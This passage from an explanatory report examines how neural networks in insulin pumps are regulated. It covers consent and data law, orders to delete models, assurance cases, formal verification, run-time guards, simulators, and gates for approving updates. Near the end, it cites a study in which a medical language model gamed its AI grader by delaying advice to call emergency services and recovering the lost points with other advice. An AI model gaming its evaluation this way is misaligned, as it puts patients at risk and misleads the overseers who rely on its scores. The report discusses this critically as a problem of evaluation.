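The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. Consent is the usual starting point, as de Man and colleagues explain, and it must be specific, informed, unambiguous and freely given. Agreement buried in a pump's terms of service would be unlikely to meet that standard. Other exceptions cover research, with rules that differ between countries, and some public health purposes, including the safety of medical devices. The public health exception might cover searching telemetry for faults, but it is a weaker basis for training a new commercial function.

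European law is also moving towards an opt-out model for some uses of health data. Under the European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, companies will be able to apply from March 2029 to use health data to train algorithms for medical devices. People can object, but nobody has to ask them first. Judging by the studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, this should produce more representative data. However, people who never hear about the use have not agreed to it, so the model loses part of the value of consent.

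US law has bigger gaps. HIPAA, the main health privacy law, binds healthcare providers, insurers and companies that work for them. It generally doesn't cover a manufacturer that receives readings directly from a wearer's own app. Some states go further, such as Washington, where a 2023 law requires consent to collect health data beyond what a company needs to provide the product the customer asked for.

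The Royal Free case shows that a worthwhile medical purpose doesn't make up for missing permission. The hospital trust wanted to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury, and argued that patients had given implied consent because the app was for their direct care. On 3 July 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. Patients would not have expected anyone to use their records to test an app. The trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project and commission an audit, but it paid no fine, and the Commissioner did not order the app deleted. The ruling was against the trust, not DeepMind, which was processing the records on the trust's behalf.

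Streams used a fixed NHS formula rather than a neural network, so the case was about testing software on patients' records, not training a model. A pump manufacturer that trains only on consented data therefore still needs a legal basis for the records it tests on, and a hospital's willingness to share them is not enough.

### Orders to delete a model

In the United States, a company that trains a model on improperly obtained data can be required to delete the model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company. Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept photographs after people closed their accounts. It had to delete those photographs and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million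 and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

The reasoning is that deleting only the data would let the company keep what it gained from them. Both cases were settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could impose such a deletion on a company that fought it. No order of this kind appears to have involved a device that treats patients.

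European regulators may have a similar power. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in a December 2024 opinion that these authorities could order the erasure of a model trained on unlawfully processed data, if that was proportionate.

Suppose the FTC found that the pump's manufacturer had trained its network on children's telemetry without parental consent, and ordered it to destroy the model within 90 days. The company could delete the copies on its servers in minutes, but the other 100,000 copies are in pumps that people are wearing.

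With the new-function update, the manufacturer could switch off the meal detector and leave the old algorithm running. Wearers would have to go back to announcing their meals, and some would forget, so even this change requires warning them and perhaps retraining them. With the replacement update, the network doses the insulin. If the manufacturer has deleted the old algorithm from the pumps to save memory, it has to send out another algorithm before removing the network. The quickest option would be to reinstall the old one, which the FDA has already cleared. A newly trained network would probably need its own clearance, which could easily take longer than 90 days. Some pumps would be offline, and some wearers would refuse the update.

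Removing a network from an implant could do more harm. If the network controlled a pacemaker that had no room for a second controller, removing it might require surgery to replace the whole device. Across thousands of patients, these operations would probably kill some people to remedy a violation of privacy, and no sensible regulator would insist on them. The order could instead ban new sales and installations of the network, take away the profits, and let existing copies run until the manufacturer had a safe replacement. This would still deprive the company of most of its gain without harming patients.

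The manufacturer can prepare for such an order by recording which data went into each version and keeping a working fallback on the device. Retraining a network of 10,000 weights without the improperly obtained data takes little work, but testing it again and getting it cleared take much more. Compressing the network doesn't avoid the problem, because a small network trained to imitate a larger one also owes its behaviour to the larger one's training data. The Everalbum settlement covered any model developed even partly with users' photographs.

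A single donor withdrawing consent is a much smaller problem. Under the GDPR, withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, so a network already trained on the donor's data can normally stay in service. This might not hold if the network had memorised the donor's records. A 41 kB network has little room for that, since *MetaboNet*'s glucose readings alone, at one byte each, would take up about 3,000 times as much space.

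### What even excellent data leave open

Suppose the manufacturer recruited 1,000 willing wearers who matched its customers and recorded every meal they ate for two weeks. It would have about 42,000 labelled meals, compared with 24 in the Oregon trial. That trial's confidence interval for the share of detections that were false was more than 30 percentage points wide. At the same detection rates, the new study's interval would be less than one point wide if detections were independent, and somewhat wider in practice because errors tend to cluster in the same people. The manufacturer would then have its first reliable figure for how often the network detects a meal that did not happen, at least in recorded data and among people like the participants.

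Recorded data are much weaker evidence of what the network's doses would do. They contain the glucose levels that followed the doses people received, and the network would give different doses. A network can also learn the wrong causes from them. People take their largest doses when they eat, so in the records a large dose often comes just before a rise in glucose. A network that learned only from this pattern could wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose. Wolff and colleagues warn that training on large datasets doesn't guarantee that a model has learned causes, and neither consent nor accurate labels would prevent this error. Engineers have to let the network control simulated patients, and then real ones, to find out what happens when its own doses change its next inputs.

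## How can the network's behaviour be checked before release?

Engineers have to decide what a network must and must not do before they let it control a device for a simulated or real patient. The international standard IEC 62304 organises this work for ordinary medical software, but it relies on someone being able to state what each part of the software is for.

### What the software standard covers

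IEC 62304 classifies software by the harm a failure could cause. The manufacturer must assume for this classification that the software will fail, so insulin-dosing software falls into the strictest class. The manufacturer then writes requirements, divides the software into units, designs each unit in detail, and tests the units separately, together and as a complete system. An auditor can trace each requirement to the unit that meets it and then to that unit's test.

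The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device rules, describes a unit as a component that the manufacturer does not divide further. A manufacturer can therefore treat a whole neural network as one unit and comply with the standard on paper. But the 10,000 weights have no individual requirements, so the only requirement is for the whole network, such as "give the same dose as the old algorithm". Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, say that using data in place of detailed specifications challenges established assurance methods.

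A new edition of IEC 62304 is unlikely to solve this soon. The version in force dates from 2015. The committee received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing another in July 2026. The Johner Institute thinks publication may not come until 2029. NSF's *IEC 62304 draft of the 2nd edition*, an undated article from a testing and certification body, describes a draft that adds planning for AI development, with its own life cycle. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that the July 2026 working draft puts the AI guidance in an informative annex, which manufacturers don't have to follow.

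In June 2026 ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply the risk management of ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). It adds no new process or requirements, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). Manufacturers therefore still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### An assurance case for the replacement update

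An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It opens that judgement to criticism. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method from the University of York for building an assurance case around a machine-learning component. The method is designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before release, so it suits a network that imitates an existing algorithm.

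Scoping comes first and starts from the dangers of the whole pump rather than from the network. The main danger is severe low glucose after too much insulin. Engineers decide how much of the protection against this danger must come from the network and how much from other parts. If separate code limits every dose, the requirements for the network can be less strict.

Next, engineers turn the danger into limits they can test. They might require that over any three hours the network's total dose stays within 0.3 units of the old algorithm's, and that an error of 10 mg/dL in one glucose reading changes the next dose by at most 0.1 units. AMLAS requires both kinds of limit, the first for performance in expected conditions and the second for robustness to small input errors. The limits are difficult to choose because an extra 0.3 units might lower glucose by 15 mg/dL in an adult but by 60 in a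 small child. The dose limit should therefore depend on the wearer's sensitivity to insulin.

The table outlines the rest of the case, using what UVA has published about its imitation network.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety requirements | A network within the limits is about as safe as the old algorithm | Simulations that add errors of known size to the old algorithm's doses | Limits that suit adults may not suit children |
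| Data (weakest evidence) | The examples cover every situation in which a wrong dose would be dangerous | 4.5 million simulated days, filtered to keep unusual cases | No sign of sensor faults among the simulated conditions |
| Learning | The design and training suit the requirements | A log of the networks tried and the reasons for rejecting them | Average error can hide rare large errors |
| Verification | The finished network meets each requirement on new inputs | Tests on separate data, mathematical proofs, or both | Tests are a sample, and proofs cover only what someone has specified |
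| Deployment | The pump as a whole stays safe with the network in it | Tests on real pumps, with the old algorithm running alongside | UVA's trials ran outside the pump |

Deployment has the least evidence so far, but ordinary hardware tests could provide it. The data are the weakest step because UVA's training examples and final test situations came from the same simulator, and more examples from it would not help. If the simulator never produces a false low reading, neither set contains one, and a network could pass every test and still dose wrongly when the reading recovers. Engineers could check for this by running the old algorithm on recordings from real pumps and on deliberately corrupted signals, then comparing its doses with the network's.

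Hawkins and colleagues also want people outside the development team to collect verification data intended to make the network fail, and to hide it from the developers. Developers who see the data may fix only the examples that failed and leave the general weakness in place. For a pump, the testers could belong to a different company. Independence matters for the whole case, because a manufacturer arguing for its own product tends to look for supporting evidence.

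AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole pump as given, so even a perfect safety case for the network would not reveal a danger that the engineers had overlooked. The 2021 version was new guidance with case studies still to come, but Paterson and colleagues report that developers have since applied it in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

### Proving a rule for every input

Tests show what a network does with the inputs that somebody chose. Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a range. A toy network with two units is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs are glucose g, between 40 and 70 mg/dL, and the trend r, between −3 and 1 mg/dL per minute:

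dose = max(0, 0.02(g − 80)) + 0.5 × max(0, 0.1r)

The rule to prove is that the pump gives no insulin when glucose is below 70. For every g in the range, 0.02(g − 80) lies between −0.8 and −0.2, so the first term is always zero. The value of 0.1r lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so max(0, 0.1r) lies between 0 and 0.1, and half of that is at most 0.05. The largest possible dose is therefore 0.05 units, at r = 1, so the rule fails. For example, the pump gives 0.05 units when glucose is 60 and rising by 1 mg/dL per minute.

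Tests with steady or falling glucose would have missed this fault, however many were run, because the dose is zero whenever r is zero or negative. Repeated doses also make the fault more harmful. Glucose rising from 40 at this rate takes half an hour to reach 70, and in that time the wearer, who is still recovering from a low, receives six doses of 0.05 units, a total of 0.3 units.

Carrying ranges through the network is fast, but in larger networks the ranges become too wide. If the output is the difference between two units that both rise with r, the method combines the highest value of one with the lowest value of the other, although no single r produces both. It may then report that an overdose is possible when it isn't. An exact method treats each unit as a switch that is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. With the switches fixed, the network is a simple linear formula, and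 a solver can find its largest output. Two units have four combinations of switch settings, but 192 units have about 6 × 10⁵⁷, so verification depends on solvers that can rule out most combinations without trying them.

Adding a run-time guard is easier than retraining the toy network and hoping that the fault disappears. A run-time guard is simple, separately checked software that limits or overrides the network's output. Here it needs only one line of code, which sets the dose to zero if glucose is below 70. A reviewer can check that line like any other code, and the rule still holds when retraining changes the network's weights.

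### Why a simple guard acts too late

The one-line guard reacts when glucose is already low, after the insulin that lowered it has been delivered. *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* (Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan) assumes that insulin takes 20 to 30 minutes to reach the blood, peaks after about 75 minutes and lasts up to four hours.

The wearer may lose consciousness even if the guard always enforces the rule "no insulin below 70". Suppose the network gives 1.5 units too many when glucose is 110 mg/dL and otherwise steady. In an adult whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, the extra insulin will eventually lower it by 75, to 35. The guard does nothing until glucose reaches 70, when the insulin already given will lower it by another 35. Withholding background insulin at that point may be too late.

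A useful guard has to predict. In its simplest form, it calculates how low glucose could go if the wearer ate nothing:

expected low = current glucose − sensitivity × (active insulin + proposed dose)

Active insulin here means only insulin beyond what the body needs to keep glucose steady. With glucose at 110 mg/dL, 0.5 units active and a sensitivity of 50 mg/dL per unit, the guard can allow up to 0.3 more units without the expected low falling below 70 mg/dL.

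The result depends heavily on the sensitivity, which varies from day to day. If exercise has raised it to 80, the same 0.3 units would lower glucose to 46. A guard that always assumed 80 would allow no insulin here, which would be safe after exercise but would give the wearer too little insulin on most other days. A predictive guard therefore needs a reliable record of recent doses, a forecast that covers the hours in which insulin acts, and a cautious allowance for error that still lets the pump deliver enough insulin.

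*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a guard of this type for a dosing program that learns by trial and error. A model forecasts glucose for each possible dose, and the guard rejects the dose if the lowest point of the forecast is below a threshold, with a similar check on the highest point. If there is too little recent history for a forecast, the guard falls back on fixed rules. A pump that lost its dose record during an update would depend on these rules, so they need as much testing as the forecast.

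*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) adds a statistical check called conformal prediction to every dose. The method uses the size of past forecasting errors to set a margin around the next forecast. A margin set to contain 95% of outcomes will generally do so, as long as future situations resemble past ones. But that figure is an average over all situations, so the margin could be wrong on most nights after heavy exercise and still meet the 95% target overall.

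### Networks that get cause and effect wrong

A guard that uses a neural network to forecast can have the same kinds of fault as the network it is supposed to limit. *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) tested whether forecasting networks had wrongly learned from pre-meal doses that insulin raises glucose.

The networks predicted glucose an hour ahead from seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses from the past half-hour. Each network had two layers of eight units. To check a network, the team gave two identical copies the same inputs, except that one copy got up to 0.1 units more insulin at one point. A solver searched for the inputs that made the prediction with extra insulin exceed the other by the most. If the largest difference is zero or less, extra insulin can never raise the prediction within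 the permitted range.

Two of the three designs failed badly. In the worse one, 0.1 units of extra insulin could raise predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. The solver's first counterexamples involved unlikely glucose patterns, so the team repeated the search with 10,800 glucose histories from a clinical trial and found violations of nearly the same size. In one violation, glucose had dropped from 81 to 43 mg/dL within half an hour. An extra 0.1 units given 15 minutes earlier raised the network's forecast from 181 to 208 mg/dL. A controller that relied on this forecast could respond to dangerously low glucose by giving insulin.

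The third design passed because the team had restricted its weights. Along every path from an insulin input to the output, the weights multiply to zero or a negative number, so more insulin can only lower the prediction or leave it unchanged. The third design's typical error was 46 mg/dL, compared with 46 and 47 for the designs that failed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished a network with a potentially fatal fault from one without it.

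The proof does not rule out other faults. A network whose forecast did not depend on insulin at all would also pass, because the forecast would never rise with the dose. A controller using such a network might keep adding insulin, since the forecast would never show any effect. Engineers would also need to prove that each unit of insulin lowers the forecast by at least some minimum amount after enough time has passed. An hour may be too short, since Kushner and colleagues note that insulin can remain in the body for more than seven hours.

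*Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* offers a more flexible restriction. Its method divides the possible situations into regions and uses a trusted model to calculate the limits that the network's output must stay within for each region. It has worked on an artificial-pancreas example, but a mistake in the trusted model would carry over into the limits.

Forecasting networks can also be part of the controller. Dutta and colleagues trained three kinds for each patient, which produce an average forecast, a plausible high and a plausible low. The networks had about 16 units and used three hours of data to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead, with an average error of about 7 mg/dL. The controller looks for doses that bring the average forecast close to the target while keeping the low forecast above one limit and the high forecast below another. If no dose meets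 all these conditions, it first drops the limit on high glucose. If there is still no suitable dose, it eventually returns to the patient's usual background rate or stops insulin.

These limits are statistical. A low forecast designed to be too high 5% of the time would be too high about 14 times a day if the controller made one every five minutes. Low glucose occurred in about 2% of 2,580 simulated runs. At every step, the controller also has to solve an optimisation problem that contains several networks, which is the kind of calculation the replacement update is supposed to eliminate.

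### Proofs that include the patient

A proof can show what happens to a patient over days of treatment only if it covers both the network and equations for the body. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) provides such a proof for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood.

The network has five inputs (drug level, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. That makes about 9,000 weights and constants, close to the size of UVA's 41 kB network. It chooses a dose every 12 hours. The team wanted to prove that the drug never exceeds a toxic level, however long treatment continues, and reduced this to a condition on a single dose:

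current level + (peak rise per unit of dose × dose) ≤ toxic level

If a dose meets this condition, the drug level stays within the limit until the next dose. By then the contributions of all earlier doses are falling, so the same argument applies to the next dose and every one after it. A solver called Marabou checks that the network meets the condition for every permitted input. Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step, checks that the condition guarantees safety indefinitely. The team reports no run times.

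The result is impressive, but it relies on a very simple model of the patient. The equations treat the body as one container with known rates of absorption and elimination. They also assume that the patient swallows the drug, but hospitals give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. The formal model includes any drug already in the blood when choosing the first dose but omits it from the total afterwards, so the guarantee over repeated doses strictly applies only to patients who start with none. Rocq can't detect a gap like this because it checks whether the proof is valid, not whether the equations describe a patient.

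The proof would not apply directly to insulin. It requires each dose to peak before the next is given, but an insulin pump doses every five minutes and the insulin peaks after more than an hour. Insulin also has no fixed toxic level, because an amount that is appropriate after dinner can be deadly before breakfast. Engineers could instead try to prove that active insulin always stays below a limit that depends on glucose, which would require modelling glucose as well as insulin.

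de Farias and Bessa (2022), in *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, prove a different property, stability, for an insulin controller whose network keeps learning in use. The network has one input, the difference between glucose and a target of 110 mg/dL, and 11 hidden units. The proof defines a quantity that combines the glucose error with the error in the weights, and shows that this quantity shrinks whenever glucose is outside a certain band around the target. Glucose must therefore end up in the band. An attraction of such proofs is that they cover every network the learning rule could produce, which matters for an adaptive model.

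The proof assumes that glucose responds to insulin according to a first-order equation, with no delay while insulin moves from the skin to the blood. It also assumes that the network's remaining error has an upper limit, but does not establish how large that limit is. If the band around the target extended 60 mg/dL either side, glucose could settle at 50 mg/dL and the controller would still count as stable. The equations also allow the controller to request negative insulin, which no pump can deliver. In simulations with more realistic equations, the controller kept 20 virtual patients in range more than 95% of the time for a week, but this result comes from testing and is not part of the proof.

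For the replacement update, the most useful proofs are probably modest ones, such as proofs that no dose exceeds a maximum, that higher glucose never leads to less insulin when everything else is equal, and that a small sensor error never changes the dose much. Vancomycert suggests that UVA's network is not too large for such proofs. The proofs should cover the final, shrunken weights and allow for rounding on the pump, because solvers usually assume exact arithmetic.

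### Patients made of equations

Before human trials, most evidence about how a dosing algorithm affects glucose comes from simulated patients. The University of Virginia and the University of Padova developed the best-known simulator. Its equations describe how glucose enters the blood from the gut and liver, how insulin travels from under the skin into the blood, and how the tissues respond. Dutta and colleagues used a version with 10 quantities that change over time and more than 40 parameters per patient. Each virtual patient is one set of these parameters, so a child and an adult have the same equations but different parameter values.

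In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-dosing algorithms. There are strong practical reasons for this substitution. An animal trial takes months and uses few animals, and a dog's response to insulin reveals little about how much people differ from one another. The simulator is based on human measurements, and the accepted version had 300 virtual children, adolescents and adults. Engineers can also repeat a dangerous simulated night exactly, changing only the algorithm. But the FDA did not accept the simulator as a substitute for human trials, and UVA still had to test its network in patients.

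The simulator leaves out much of ordinary life. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) describes how researchers have extended such models to cover physical activity and changes in insulin sensitivity within a day. A standard simulation still doesn't include a stomach infection, an evening of drinking or a kinked tube unless engineers add them. It is also hard to make a virtual copy of a particular person, because some of the parameters change over time and some of the quantities in the equations can be measured only with radioactive tracers.

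The choice of virtual patient can greatly affect test results. Dutta and colleagues' controller kept glucose in range 93% of the time in patients simulated with the UVA/Padova equations, but only 69% of the time in patients simulated by neural networks trained on data from real people. The team suspects that errors in those networks contributed to the difference, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, because results can differ this much between simulators, a manufacturer should not rely on just one.

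Statistical guarantees have the same limitation. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) used an open-source version of the simulator to find, with 95% confidence, which meal times and sizes keep a virtual adolescent's glucose below a ceiling. The confidence level accounts for the limited number of simulations, not for differences between the simulator and a real adolescent. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require separate evidence that a simulator represents the conditions of use well enough.

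These omissions matter more for the new-function update than for the replacement update. To test the replacement update, engineers compare two doses for the same situation, so the simulator only has to supply realistic situations. An error in its insulin equations would affect which situations come up, but not the comparison. With the new-function update, the equations determine whether a simulated dose for a meal that nobody ate leads to dangerously low blood sugar. If they underestimate the effect of insulin after exercise, the simulation will show a harmless dip where a real person would need help.

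### Does a guard make the network's opacity harmless?

A good guard between the network and the motor reduces the need to understand the network, but does not eliminate it. Engineers can check the guard line by line, and the network then chooses only among doses that are already safe. AMLAS allows less demanding requirements for a network when conventional software provides a backup.

For overdoses, the argument is largely right, provided the guard is predictive and makes cautious assumptions. An important exception is a fault that affects both the network and the guard. If the sensor reads 180 when glucose is 90, the network will give too much insulin and the guard will allow the dose, because both use the same reading. A guard needs an independent way to detect bad readings, such as a check for physiologically impossible jumps.

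The argument fails for treatment that is poor but breaks no safety limit. A network that gave no insulin would comply with every limit on low glucose, yet the patient could become dangerously ill within a day. The vancomycin proof has the same weakness, since a network that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy it while the infection spread. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients. If a network gave slightly too little insulin after every dinner, the fault would be harder to notice because no single dose would look wrong, but years of raised glucose can damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves.

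A second limit, on high glucose, helps only partly, because sometimes no dose satisfies both limits. Dutta and colleagues' controller gives up the high-glucose limit first, which is sensible because low glucose kills faster. But the guard then determines the treatment. If this happens often, the wearer is effectively using a crude rule-based pump, and trial results for the network no longer describe the treatment the wearer gets.

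The old algorithm is an almost ideal guard for the replacement update. The pump could calculate both doses and use the old algorithm's dose whenever they differ by more than a set amount. This would prevent both undertreatment and overdoses, at least compared with the old pump. But if the pump runs the old algorithm every five minutes, the network is unnecessary. As a compromise, the pump could run the old algorithm only when an error would be most dangerous, such as when glucose is falling at night. That would save computation and battery, but not memory.

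No such reference exists for the new-function update. Engineers could justify a limit of about one unit on each automatic meal dose without knowing how the network recognises a meal. But a network that detected meals at random could comply with the same limit, so only a trial can show whether the real network's doses improve patients' glucose levels.

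## How can a manufacturer show that an update is better and changed only what was intended?

A trial may show that the first version of a meal-detecting network is safe enough, but the manufacturer will probably want to retrain the network, perhaps every year. A new trial for each version would be slow and expensive. However, each later version has a predecessor with a known record, so engineers can run both on the same data and compare them. Even so, the pump can get worse for wearers over a series of updates, even if each comparison looks fair.

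### How small losses add up

Some updates have a goal other than better accuracy, such as supporting another glucose sensor or using less battery. For these, the manufacturer only has to show that the new version is no less accurate. No test can prove that two versions are exactly equal, so before testing, the manufacturer sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy that still counts as no worse. The new version passes if the data rule out a bigger loss, usually with 95% confidence.

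Suppose the network detects 83% of meals and the margin is one percentage point. If each version scores just under a point lower than the one before, ten updates can lower detection to about 73%, even though each passed its test. This gradual decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where it can happen when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last.

A bigger test doesn't prevent bio-creep. Suppose the old and new versions disagree about 4% of meals, and the new one is actually half a point worse. A test with about 2,500 labelled meals would pass an equally good version 80% of the time and this worse one about a third of the time. With 42,000 meals, the worse version would pass almost every time, because the test would be precise enough to show that the loss is under a point. That result would be correct, but the next update would then be compared with a worse version,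 so the standard would drop with each such update.

### Which earlier version to compare with

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated several policies for approving updates automatically. Most required a new version to be non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. The measures were sensitivity (the share of real cases the software finds) and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it clears), each with a margin of five points.

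In one simulation, designed to cause bio-creep, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures swapping roles each time. Any single step looks acceptable, but two consecutive steps lower both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

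| Policy | Versions that steadily get worse | Versions that improve, then alternate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the first version | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing only with the latest version led to a loss of seven points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version allows later updates to undo almost all of the software's improvement. Only comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

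The FDA's guidance on change plans recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one. That would stop performance from falling far below its starting level, but the device could still lose later improvements. If detection had risen from 83% to 90%, eight one-point losses could bring it down to 82%, and every version would pass both comparisons if they allowed a one-point loss. The manufacturer could prevent this by also comparing each new version with the best one so far, which takes little extra work if it has kept the old networks.

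Frequent testing also makes it more likely that a bad version eventually passes by luck. The policy in the last row therefore has an error budget. Each proposed version uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again after a set number of rounds. In the simulations, the budget kept the expected number of bad approvals within a 15-round window at or below 0.2.

The disadvantage of the error budget is that it delays improvements. When every proposed version was much better than the last, average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.753 with the error budget, 0.771 when the policy compared only with the latest version, and 0.790 when it approved everything without testing. All three policies ended at about 0.80. For software that triggers insulin doses, waiting somewhat longer for an improvement seems reasonable.

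Feng and colleagues considered only software that informs decisions, not devices that treat patients. Their policies suit the meal detector's accuracy, because engineers can count the meals it misses and the meals it reports falsely. The policies don't show whether the resulting doses are good for the wearer.

### When patients or sensors change

All these policies assume that past data predict future performance. Feng and colleagues also simulated versions whose performance rose and fell over time. The error budget still worked as long as the versions kept the same ranking. When the ranking changed, the policy approved versions that were better only temporarily, and sensitivity ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 for keeping the first version. Something similar could happen to the pump if a new version did better with the current glucose sensor but worse with its replacement, and wearers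 gradually switched sensors.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes running several approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to approving everything, and giving more weight to those that have recently led to fewer errors. One strategy is always to abstain, which means the software makes no prediction and receives a fixed penalty instead. If the population changes by no more than an assumed amount between rounds, the method can be set to keep the average loss below this penalty plus a chosen margin.

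In four simulations, a version of the method with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best single strategy. Feng also tested the method on predicting hospital deaths from intensive-care records from 2009 to 2019. The loss of a model that was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10, while the method kept the average loss at about 0.08. Approving every retrained model did slightly better, at 0.075, but nobody could have known in advance that this would be safe. When the task was to predict star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews, a fixed model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over ten years, and the method did almost as well as the best strategy.

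A meal detector could abstain by leaving the dose to the wearer, but a network that has replaced the pump's whole dosing algorithm could abstain only if the old algorithm was still on the pump. The method also needs newly labelled data in every round. It uses a weighted average of versions and keeps changing the weights in that average, so the pump would no longer have a locked model. It would be simpler for a manufacturer to repeat the comparison between versions on recent data, separately for each type of sensor, and return to an earlier version if the ranking changed.

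### Gains that are not real

Engineers usually train more than one candidate for an update. Suppose they train 20 networks, each with a true detection rate of 83%, and test them all on 500 meals. If the networks' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 86% on average by luck, and the team would report a three-point gain that doesn't exist. The bias arises because the team used the same data to choose the network and to measure its performance.

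Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, calls an update a false improvement if it scores better on the data used to choose it but no better on separate data. The paper, published in October 2026, tests a gate that decides whether to accept an update. In the main experiments, engineers first train the underlying models on 630 cases and set aside another 1,800 for the gate, which are divided into three groups of 600. The gate then works as follows:

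1. It selects the best of 173 candidates on two of the groups and compares that candidate with the current model on the third. The candidates differ in how they combine models and in how high a score must be to count as positive.
2. It repeats this so that each group serves once as the test, and pools the results.
3. It draws 20,000 random resamples of the pooled results and calculates the gain in each.
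4. It accepts the update only if the gain exceeds half a point in at least about 95% of the resamples.

After accepting an update, the gate selects the final candidate again using all 1,800 cases. Sunaryono then checked that candidate on a reference set not used in the decision, and compared the gate with the common practice of accepting any update that scores higher.

On 12 retrospective clinical tasks, 20.0% of the updates accepted under the common practice were false improvements, compared with none of the 1,199 accepted by the gate. This result is less certain than it looks because the 12 tasks came from only six sources, and all the false improvements came from two of them, both US health surveys. When Sunaryono treated each source as one unit, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The test was also a second attempt, after an earlier run on the same tasks with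 a different measure had failed one of its preset criteria. However, the gate also reduced false improvements in four other collections of data, from between 12.5% and 25.6% to at most 1.7%.

Small gains were the least reliable. Across the five collections, 38% to 64% of accepted gains of half a point or less were false, compared with at most 4% of gains above two points. This is unsurprising, since half a point of accuracy on 1,800 cases is only nine cases. On the clinical tasks, requiring a clear gain of more than half a point eliminated false improvements even without separating the data into groups. Separating the data made more difference in some of the other collections.

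### Better by which measure?

An update can improve on one measure and still be bad for patients. The main clinical measure in Sunaryono's study counted one correct positive as worth four false ones. The accepted updates improved on this measure by adding about 91 correct positives and 197 false ones per 1,000 patients, which raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386. That might be acceptable if a flag leads to a referral. In the pump, a false positive means giving insulin for a meal that nobody ate, so an update with that result would be dangerous.

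The gate's usefulness also depended on the measure. With balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), only 0.3% of updates accepted under the common practice were false improvements, compared with 0.4% under the gate.

If engineers repeatedly choose versions by one score, they also favour errors that the score misses. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in language models graded by other AI models. In one study it cites, a medical model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to recover the lost points by adding other advice. Similarly, engineers who keep whichever network does best in a pump's simulator might end up with one that responds badly to anything the simulator leaves out, such as false low readings.

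Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the update directly with the old version on a sealed set of cases that nobody has used in development. The team should decide in advance on the non-inferiority criteria and on which results would trigger a return to the old version. They also warn that a sealed set is no longer independent once its results guide further changes. If engineers fix a network by studying the cases it failed, they need new cases for the next test.

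### Good updates that the gate rejects

A strict gate also rejects real improvements. Sunaryono found that, depending on the collection, the gate accepted 34% to 80% as many updates that improved the reference score by more than half a point as the common practice did. The percentage was highest for the clinical tasks, where the gate accepted 49.9 such updates per 100 decisions, compared with 62.4 under the common practice. In a collection of 11 new datasets, it accepted 24.9 compared with 59.5, so it rejected more than half of the worthwhile updates.

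A simpler method is to reserve part of the data for a single final test. This accepted about as few false improvements, but it also accepted fewer updates overall because it made less use of the data. A manufacturer with plenty of labelled meals might still prefer it, since an FDA reviewer could check it more easily. All the results come from tabular data and fairly simple models, not from continuous signals such as glucose readings.

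The most serious mistake would be to reject a safety fix. Suppose the detector causes a wrong dose when a sensor recovers from a false low, and this happens in one test case in 1,000. Even a perfect fix would raise overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so a gate that requires a gain of 0.5 points would reject it. The manufacturer should test such a fix on a separate set of sensor recoveries, require a clear improvement there, and require only non-inferiority elsewhere.

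### Did anything else change?

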